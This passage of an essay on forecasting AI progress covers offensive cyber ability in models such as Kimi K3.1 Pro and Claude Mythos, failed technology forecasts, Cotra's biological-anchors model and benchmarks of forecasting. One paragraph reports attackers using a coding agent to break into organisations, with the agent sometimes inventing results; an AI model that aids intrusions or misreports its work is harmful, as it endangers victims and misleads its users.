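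The four percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, so the test probably had only 21 tasks, and the model solved two fewer with the data removed. That difference could easily be chance, because a model that solves a hard task once may fail it the next time. The ten-task gap between Kimi K3 and the released model is much harder to explain by chance.

The simplest explanation is that most of the ability comes from general programming skill. The new model solved 10 more tasks than its predecessor despite the removal, and would have solved 12 more without it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. Such training could teach a model to read unfamiliar code, form a plan and recover from mistakes, which an attacker also needs to do.

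There are other explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security, and later training could have made that knowledge more useful. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. Finally, Kimi K3 may have been unusually weak at hacking to begin with. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and produced no full exploit in 41 tasks (CAISI (2026)). The Decoder suggests this could result from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so their answers would pass on little of that skill, and further training might close the gap quickly. A better experiment would train one model from the start without any security text and an otherwise identical model with it.

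The removal did not make the model harmless. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in a December test on three new practice networks with stronger defences, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic had released in June. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to undo once anyone can download a model. For hacking, though, the filter may also have to remove ordinary programming, which few developers would accept.

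### Earlier public signs

The jump followed at least a year and a half of visible progress. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in a development version of SQLite, a widely used database program. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, rose quickly during 2025. CAISI published scores of 16.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 (released in January), 46.9 percent for Claude Opus 4 (May) and 73.5 percent for GPT-5 (August). These models come from different companies, so the scores are a better measure of how the best available results rose than of any one developer's progress.

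The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whole systems, which seven teams built by combining language models with older tools for analysing programs. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

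Real attackers were using AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though people chose the targets and the model sometimes invented results. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking mostly as a hypothetical risk in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026.

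The last clear sign came in February 2026, two months before the announcement, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump. These signs were all public, but most concerned finding flaws, the skill in which Mythos Preview's advantage is least certain. Cheng and colleagues write that even the strongest models available in February could barely develop exploits in simulations with most defences turned off.

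### Forecasts written before April 2026

DARPA named part of the combination when it announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. It wanted teams to use the leading AI companies' models to find and repair flaws automatically, and it set a date for the final. The goal was defensive, and DARPA didn't mention models that could attack on their own. The lead time from that announcement was two years and eight months.

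*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, came closest to describing the event. In the scenario's late 2025, the training that teaches a model to program and browse the web on its own also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic gave much the same explanation a year after the scenario was published. The scenario's leading company also keeps a stronger model from the public, citing dangers that include hacking into other companies' servers, but it does so in January 2027, nine months later than Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

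In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its models' success rate on hacking puzzles had risen in its own tests from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, and that it expected the trend to continue. It was preparing as if each new model might reach "High", a company risk threshold at which a model could, for example, write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. OpenAI also said that its security agent, Aardvark, had already found new flaws in open-source software.

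| Text | Ingredients | Combination | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2023 | yes | yes | as a goal, for defence only | of the contest |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | yes | yes | in part | yes, for a less capable hacker |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | no | no | yes | only "each new model" |

*AI 2027* does about as well on the test as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did for chatbots. They share an author, so luck is a somewhat less likely explanation, though both depend on the assumption that scaling would continue. OpenAI's text explained less but would have been more useful to a company deciding when to fix its software, because it described a recent, steep trend and came only four months before the announcement.

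Some expectations inside the companies were less accurate. When Anthropic first published results on SCONE-bench in 2025, the amount of money its models could steal in simulation was doubling every 1.1 months, and its researchers expected this growth to level off eventually. Instead, it sped up over the next few months, and Cheng and colleagues report a doubling time of 0.7 months for later models. The researchers gave no date for the slowdown, so their forecast could still prove right.

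A well-known false alarm also gave people some reason to doubt Anthropic's announcement until outsiders had tested Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse the model to produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

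## Combinations that were expected and failed or came late

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is one of many AI predictions that did not come true. Such failures need studying alongside the six successes, because a method that predicts every success is useless if it also raises dozens of false alarms. Four well-known disappointments show how reasonable expectations can fail: Japan's Fifth Generation computers, a way of training vision networks without labels, driverless cars, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement about radiologists.

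Some combinations fail because the ingredients don't work well together or because one of them proves unnecessary. Others work, but years later than forecast. A machine may also be able to do a task long before many people use it that way. A forecast that was wrong only about use could still have been a good early warning of a dangerous ability.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, recalled that the West was shocked by the plan to integrate "technologies that were still seen as distinct". Anyone searching for promising combinations would have ranked this one first.

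The main ingredients were parallel computers and logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982) uses the parts of a bicycle as an example. One rule is that x is contained in z if x is part of y and y is contained in z. Given that a tyre is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a bicycle, the computer can work out that a bicycle contains a tyre. If several rules could answer a question, different processors can try them at the same time. Processors can also work on the two conditions of a single rule simultaneously, but this is harder when the conditions share an unknown such as y, because both must hold for the same value of it.

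Kowalski, one of the inventors of logic programming, wrote that the target for 1990 was a highly parallel logic machine for "knowledge information processing". A small prototype with 24 microprocessors already existed. He named the ingredients, the combination and the date, but was vague about the result.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project delivered its machines a little late. Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) reports that after seven years the project had built a computer with 64 processors, while an American analyst recalled a promise of 1,000. The computer couldn't talk, and the project's leaders admitted that they had not made the expected advances in AI. According to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, the project produced five models, one with 512 processors,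 and cost about 54 billion yen over 11 years. An evaluation by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and others found that the machines reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range. But the applications were only demonstrations, and the Japanese manufacturers became disenchanted.

The two main ingredients were also hard to combine. When a rule fails, the logic language Prolog goes back and tries another, which is hard to coordinate across many processors working at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the project therefore left this feature out. Its machines committed to the first rule that passed an initial test, so they lost much of the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

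Shapiro (1992), whose own research had influenced this change of language, thought the project had reached its technological goals. Its applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. He attributed this partly to a lack of time but mainly to the artificial setting, in which people wrote applications they didn't need. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström add in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that most of the software ran on proprietary hardware, so other researchers couldn't try it. Meanwhile, ordinary computers became fast enough to make the special machines unattractive.

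John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had predicted much of this in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had "little doubt" that the project would succeed in building parallel logic machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he wrote that common-sense reasoning required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project's institute, he asked who was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

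Logic programming on parallel machines was therefore the wrong combination for the AI of the 1990s, but the project's premise that AI would need parallel hardware was correct. AlexNet showed this 20 years after the project ended, using a neural network instead of logical rules and running on graphics chips already sold to millions of gamers.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining for vision

Until about 2006, networks with many layers were very hard to train, because backpropagation multiplies the correction at each layer by the slope of the unit's function. For a common S-shaped function, this slope is at most 0.25. Unless large weights make up for it, the correction may shrink over six layers to 0.25<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.00024 of its original size, and the first layers then learn almost nothing.

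*Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network* (2021) describes a way around this that Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2006. They trained one pair of layers at a time. The upper layer of each pair learned, without labels, to represent the patterns in the lower one, and its output became the training data for the next pair. Finally, they added labels and trained the whole network with backpropagation, which now started from sensible weights.

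Unlabelled photographs were plentiful and labelled ones were expensive, so unsupervised pretraining looked like the natural way to build deep vision networks. Schmidhuber's overview *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the name "deep learning" to this period. Raina and colleagues wanted to speed up unsupervised learning with GPUs in 2009. As late as June 2012, researchers at Google and Stanford used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube, and one of its units learned to respond to cats. Four months later, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest without unsupervised pretraining.

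*Representation Learning* (2012), a review apparently updated after AlexNet, suggests that pretraining works as a prior, a built-in assumption about which weights are plausible. A network with enough labelled examples needs this help less. GPUs also allowed much longer training, while better starting weights and rectified linear units kept the corrections to the weights from vanishing. *Representation Learning* asks why nobody had discovered this combination sooner.

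In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues set a record on small images of handwritten digits with a deep network and no pretraining. They used ordinary backpropagation, a GPU and many distorted copies of the training images. Other researchers studied whether pretraining was needed, but on unsuitable data. *Behavior and performance of the deep belief networks on image classification* (2009) was meant to compare training with and without unsupervised pretraining, but its networks received counts of hand-designed image features instead of the images themselves.

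The 2012 advance in vision, then, did not need pretraining. The broader idea of pretraining succeeded in language six years later, when GPT-1 learned from unlabelled books before training on labelled tasks, though it trained all its layers at once rather than one by one. The forecasters of 2006 therefore had the wrong combination if their idea was layer-by-layer pretraining, but only the wrong date if it was pretraining in general.

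### Driverless cars by about 2020

The ingredients of the driverless car were cameras, radar, laser scanners, detailed maps and software that recognises objects. In 2004 no vehicle finished a desert race organised by DARPA, and the best covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. AlexNet later made the recognition software look far more promising.

Forecasts with specific dates soon followed. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, expected ordinary people to be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021, and listed laser sensors, machine learning and three-dimensional maps among its investments. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

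Cars became able to drive without a human roughly when people had expected, but they did not come into wide use. In October 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Argo AI, which Ford was relying on, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025, while Musk had forecast a million robotaxis for 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but most cities still had no driverless cars.

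The main difficulty was rare events. A car that handles 99.9 percent of situations is an impressive demonstration and a terrible taxi. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse, it would have to drive

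−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Companies could run more cars, use simulations or count lesser accidents, which are more frequent, so this wasn't a forecast of the delay. But it was public four months before Ford's announcement, and it showed that a safe-looking prototype was weak evidence for mass use within five years.

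### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ingredients were the networks that had won ImageNet and hospitals' large existing archives of digital scans.

He was soon right about some narrow tasks. In 2017 a Stanford group reported that its network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The final results of a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women appeared in January 2026. Compared with standard screening, radiologists who used AI had 44 percent fewer readings to do, and 12 percent fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds.

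But demand for radiologists did not fall. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record of about 1,200 places, and the Mayo Clinic had about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Radiologists also choose examinations, talk to patients and other doctors, and carry out procedures. Most early programs were designed to detect one or a few conditions on one type of scan, and they often performed worse in a new hospital. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, but it didn't help in hospitals the network hadn't been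 trained on.

Hinton's advice made sense only if his prediction about image analysis came true and hospitals, regulators and insurers then let the software replace people. Someone who started specialist training in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and expected to work for decades, so following the advice would have made today's shortage worse.

### Was early AI as over-promised as its reputation suggests?

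Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the common story that AI researchers have always promised too much, which these cases fit. He read many of the old forecasts in context for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it.

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

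Other forecasts were as bad as their reputation. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine to around 1994.

A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is better evidence of what the field expected than famous quotations are. Of those who answered, 27 percent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. The field was much more cautious than its best-known members, but a majority still expected human-level intelligence by 2022, which was too early.

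Muehlhauser concludes that the second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Senior researchers warned against the hype at the time. In a 1984 panel discussion (published as Schank, Chandrasekaran and McDermott, 1985), Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Fifth Generation went nowhere and autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". He wanted the field to prevent this and did not present it as a forecast.

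### Could anyone have told the difference?

The four-step foresight test doesn't separate these disappointments from the successes:

| Forecast | Ingredients | Combination | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalski, 1982 | yes | yes | in part | 1990 |
| Hopes for pretraining, from 2006 | yes | yes | loosely | no |
| Ford, 2016 | yes | yes | yes | 2021 |
| Hinton, 2016 | in part | yes | yes | 2021, perhaps 2026 |

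Ford's announcement scores better on the test than almost any text that preceded the six successes. The test measures how specific a forecast was, so a wrong forecast can still score well.

The harm a mistake can do is a better guide to which combinations would come late. AlexNet won its contest despite an error rate of 15 percent. A chatbot's user can ask again, Lean rejects a bad proof, and a hacking program can try thousands of times. Self-driving cars and cancer diagnosis don't leave the same room for mistakes, so the last few percent of reliability take years of work, and other people have to approve the result. Anyone could have noticed this difference in 2016. It was a reason to doubt the predicted dates for widespread use, but not to rule out the abilities themselves.

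It also matters whether all the ingredients exist. Nearly everything needed for AlexNet could be bought or downloaded, whereas the Fifth Generation project depended on common-sense reasoning that nobody knew how to build. McCarthy saw this problem within two years of the project's start. For pretraining, the most useful evidence was an experiment that didn't use it, and such an experiment on small images was available from 2010.

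Part of the contrast between driverless cars and AlexNet comes from the choice of measure. The cars were a success in 2020 if judged by the first public rides without a driver, and people would have called AlexNet a failure if they had judged it by how many workers it replaced.

Critics who turned out to be right are also easier to find afterwards. Muehlhauser guesses that with more than 40 hours of study in the 1960s he would probably have shared the doubts of sceptics such as Claude Shannon, but with fewer than 15 he might have believed the optimists. He admits he can't know how he would have read the sceptics without knowing what happened in the next 50 years. McCarthy objected that a missing ingredient needs a discovery nobody can schedule, and he was right about the Fifth Generation. Gary Marcus made a similar objection to language models in January 2020, four months before GPT-3.

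## How well forecasts of research have done when measured

Failed forecasts are easier to count when someone collects predictions in advance and later scores all of them. Researchers have done this with several kinds of forecast since 2020. When forecasts about AI were wrong, progress was usually faster than predicted.

### Cotra's forecast from separate trends

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecast each input to AI separately, then combined the results to estimate when a company could first afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Daniel Kokotajlo drew on this forecast in his 2021 essay.

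Cotra began with the compute needed to train TAI using 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this figure, so she made six estimates and weighted them by how plausible she found them. One was based on the computation a human brain does in 32 years, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and another on the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She then projected how much better algorithms would reduce the compute required, and how much cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the compute a company could buy. Her median date for when a company could afford to train TAI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

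In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said her model's estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. But the most damaging error was in a part of the model that had received much less attention.

Scott Alexander compared the trends with events in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make compute 30 percent more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent, which means a tripling. Over five years, the gains are:

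- assumed: 1.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3.7
- actual: 3<sup>5</sup> = 243

After five years, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 65. At 30 percent a year, the same progress would have taken 21 years.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. That is a rate of 68 percent a year, or a factor of 13 in five years. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but not on transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for a factor of about 3.6 in her error, and her choice of evidence accounts for the remaining factor of 18. Alexander thinks the evidence understated progress because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements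 left to find, while the most advanced models still had many.

The model's weak point, its treatment of algorithmic progress, was visible in advance. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this passage in a critique at the time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such trends instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

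Alexander took his figures from *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson, but the two accounts don't quite agree. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in compute alone, so one of his two uses of that number may be a mistake. Crox writes that Davidson's model predicted 2.5-fold growth a year and that actual growth was about 12-fold. Compounded over five years, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 230 using Alexander's figures and about 2,500 using Crox's.

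Alexander also credits the corrected growth rates with moving the model's date for human-level AI from 2040 to 2030. According to Crox, they move it only to late 2034, which is a little over half of the shift. The rest comes from his estimate that the AI models of 2024 could already automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to ground in data.

No one has shown that 2050 is wrong. Alexander judged the date by what forecasters believed in 2026, which is a much weaker test than waiting to see when the event happens.

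### Contests on benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Most of the attention went to MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level). He reported the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

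| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual, June 2022 | Actual, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% | 86.4% |

The forecasters had given a probability for every possible score, and they had considered both 2022 results very unlikely. They did better on the other two benchmarks. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and resistance to deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

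The contest website limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance that the best MATH score would be above 50 percent even in 2026.

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which combined a large language model, a lot of mathematical text, written reasoning steps and a majority vote over many answers. Google published it on the day of the deadline, raising the best score from about 7 to 50.3 percent. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, so a single deadline is a crude test of a forecast when progress comes in jumps.

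In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following year, partly by listing possible improvements and how many percentage points each might add to the MATH score. The list included better ways to choose between many answers (8 points, perhaps up to 25), further training on mathematics (about 5), better step-by-step prompting (3 to 5, perhaps 10) and a better balance between model size and training text (4). He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and his full forecast allowed for more. The score rose by 19 points, slightly less than his median forecast. His MMLU forecast was slightly too low. The average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did a little better than he did.

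Steinhardt then checked the reasons behind his forecast. He attributed about 11 points of the rise to a larger and better-trained model and 8 to training on worked solutions that the model had written itself. This breakdown is his guess, since nobody ran experiments to separate the effects. He had forgotten that larger models usually also get more text, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. The case is still encouraging for forecasting from ingredients, but he looked only one year ahead, and most of the ingredients had already worked together in Minerva.

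Another contest gave forecasters longer. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. The forecasters had given these average probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
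|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results aren't independent, because much the same improvements to language models produced all of them. But the forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually removed.

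Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving figures, which favours both rules. Neither rule can predict a capability jump, so a forecaster could have a very good average score and still miss all six advances from AlexNet to Mythos Preview.

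### Surveys of experts

Large surveys often ask about dates too distant to score, but repeating them can still show whether the answers are stable. In 2022 AI Impacts asked 738 machine-learning researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Together they gave a 50 percent chance of this by about 2060. When AI Impacts repeated the survey a year later with nearly 2,800 researchers, the date had moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but a 13-year shift still suggests that the earlier answer was not firm.

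The 2022 researchers also put a 50 percent chance on machines being able to do every human task by 2060, but every human job only by 2164. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap shows, before either date arrives, that at least one of the answers must have been badly thought through.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a newer project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Bazir, in the news article *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives their answer as 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year after the survey closed.

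In spring 2026 LEAP asked experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had already happened. Anthropic had announced the model in early April, so panellists could have known that a strong result might be coming.

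The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. Cotra gave the same year in answer to a different question. Alexander's remark that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" therefore reflects the views of some people in the debate better than those of this panel.

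Forecasters can also be too early. The State of AI Report, an annual industry report, makes predictions for the following 12 months and grades them in *Predictions*. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which did not happen within a year but did happen later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report concludes that its misses were mostly about timing.

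### Predicting which ideas will meet

If advances come from combinations, predicting which ideas researchers will combine next might help foresee them. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) collected 143,000 AI papers published between 1992 and 2020 and extracted 64,719 concepts from their titles and abstracts. It linked two concepts if both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. The resulting network has 17.9 million links, less than 1 percent of the 2.1 billion possible pairs.

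To test predictions, they took 10 million pairs of concepts that had no link one, three or five years before 2021. Ten methods then ranked the pairs by how likely they were to gain a link by 2021. The best methods combined machine learning with features chosen by people, such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbours the two shared. For example, if "dropout" and "speech recognition" both have links to "neural network", "overfitting" and dozens of other concepts, somebody will probably mention them together soon.

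Krenn and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a method ranked a pair that gained a link above one that didn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The best methods reached 93 percent, and over 99.5 percent for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

These figures would be less impressive in practice, because only 1 to 3 percent of pairs gained a link. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million pairs gain one. A method with roughly 93 percent accuracy might find 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others. It would then flag 160,000 pairs correctly and 980,000 wrongly, so about six in seven flagged pairs would be errors. The methods also had some help from hindsight, because the list of concepts came from all the papers up to 2020 and included some that had no links at the time of the forecast.

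Even correctly predicting a link does little to help predict a capability jump. A link records only that a paper mentioned two concepts, perhaps to compare them, not how well they worked together. The link between convolutional networks and graphics chips was six years old when AlexNet won, and AlexNet also needed a third ingredient, ImageNet. GPT-3 needed a billion-dollar investment that no abstract would have mentioned. Some of the most connected concepts in the network, such as "real world", "large scale" and "experimental result", aren't ingredients.

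### AI models as research forecasters

A language model that has read the literature could in principle predict both combinations and results. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026) with a benchmark called CUSP, which covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields, including biology, physics and AI. Its four types of question test several parts of foresight separately. The results for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models tested, cover only advances after August 2025, when its training data ended.

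| Question | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods will achieve the advance? | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will the advance happen by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Propose a method yourself | 5.0 out of 10 | no guessing score |
| When will it happen? | 9.5 months too late on average | no guessing score |

GPT-5.4 was good at picking the right method from four options but much worse at proposing one itself. Its proposals were often feasible, but they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with the method scientists had actually used. Proposing a method is closer to the task of an observer looking for dangerous combinations, who has no short list of options that includes the right answer.

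Wu and colleagues add that always answering "no" to the yes-or-no questions would have scored 57 percent, better than any model. This comparison looks unfair, because they averaged the models' scores over each question and its negation, and always answering "no" should score about 50 percent when measured the same way.

The yes-or-no result may also be weaker evidence about foresight than it seems. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 percent on advances from before August 2025, some of which it had probably read about. This is probably because the benchmark creates false predictions by altering real findings. In one pair of questions, the real finding was that drugs acting in a certain way strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without adding side effects on breathing and the heart. In the altered version, drugs of the same kind did not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. Telling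 such versions apart requires knowing how a particular experiment turned out, which is much harder than judging whether a field is about to advance.

Selection probably exaggerates the errors in dates as well. Every advance in the date questions had happened by March 2026, so GPT-5.4's guesses could be years too late but at most about seven months too early. The benchmark leaves out advances that people expected by then but that have still not happened. One question avoided this problem because it asked about a future event. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6 percent, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

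Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o, one of the models tested, answered 52.5 percent correctly. People also chose the right method 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4o. But many of the advances were already public when the participants took the test. Although they were told to skip any they recognised, vague memories may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also two years old by then, so the comparison doesn't show that people beat the newest models.

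*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting without the list of answers. In its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, a model receives papers published up to a certain month in one of 52 areas of machine learning and proposes five research ideas. Another AI model then checks whether papers from roughly the next four months match any of those ideas. Each area is tested from 12 starting months, for a total of 624 trials.

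At least one of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a later paper in 49 percent of trials when it worked from up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76 percent when it first condensed a larger set of papers into one paragraph. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 95 percent with the same summarising method. But its ideas were vaguer, averaging 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 12, where 12 is the vaguest, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across the models compared, ideas in the vaguest group matched a later paper 41 percent of the time, and those in the most specific group 21 percent.

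Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen's lead is due to vagueness. A prediction as vague as "researchers will try to make language models more efficient" would be right every month but uninformative. It is also hard to decide whether an idea matches a paper. In an earlier version of the study, eight people judged pairs of ideas and papers, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

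### AI models in general forecasting contests

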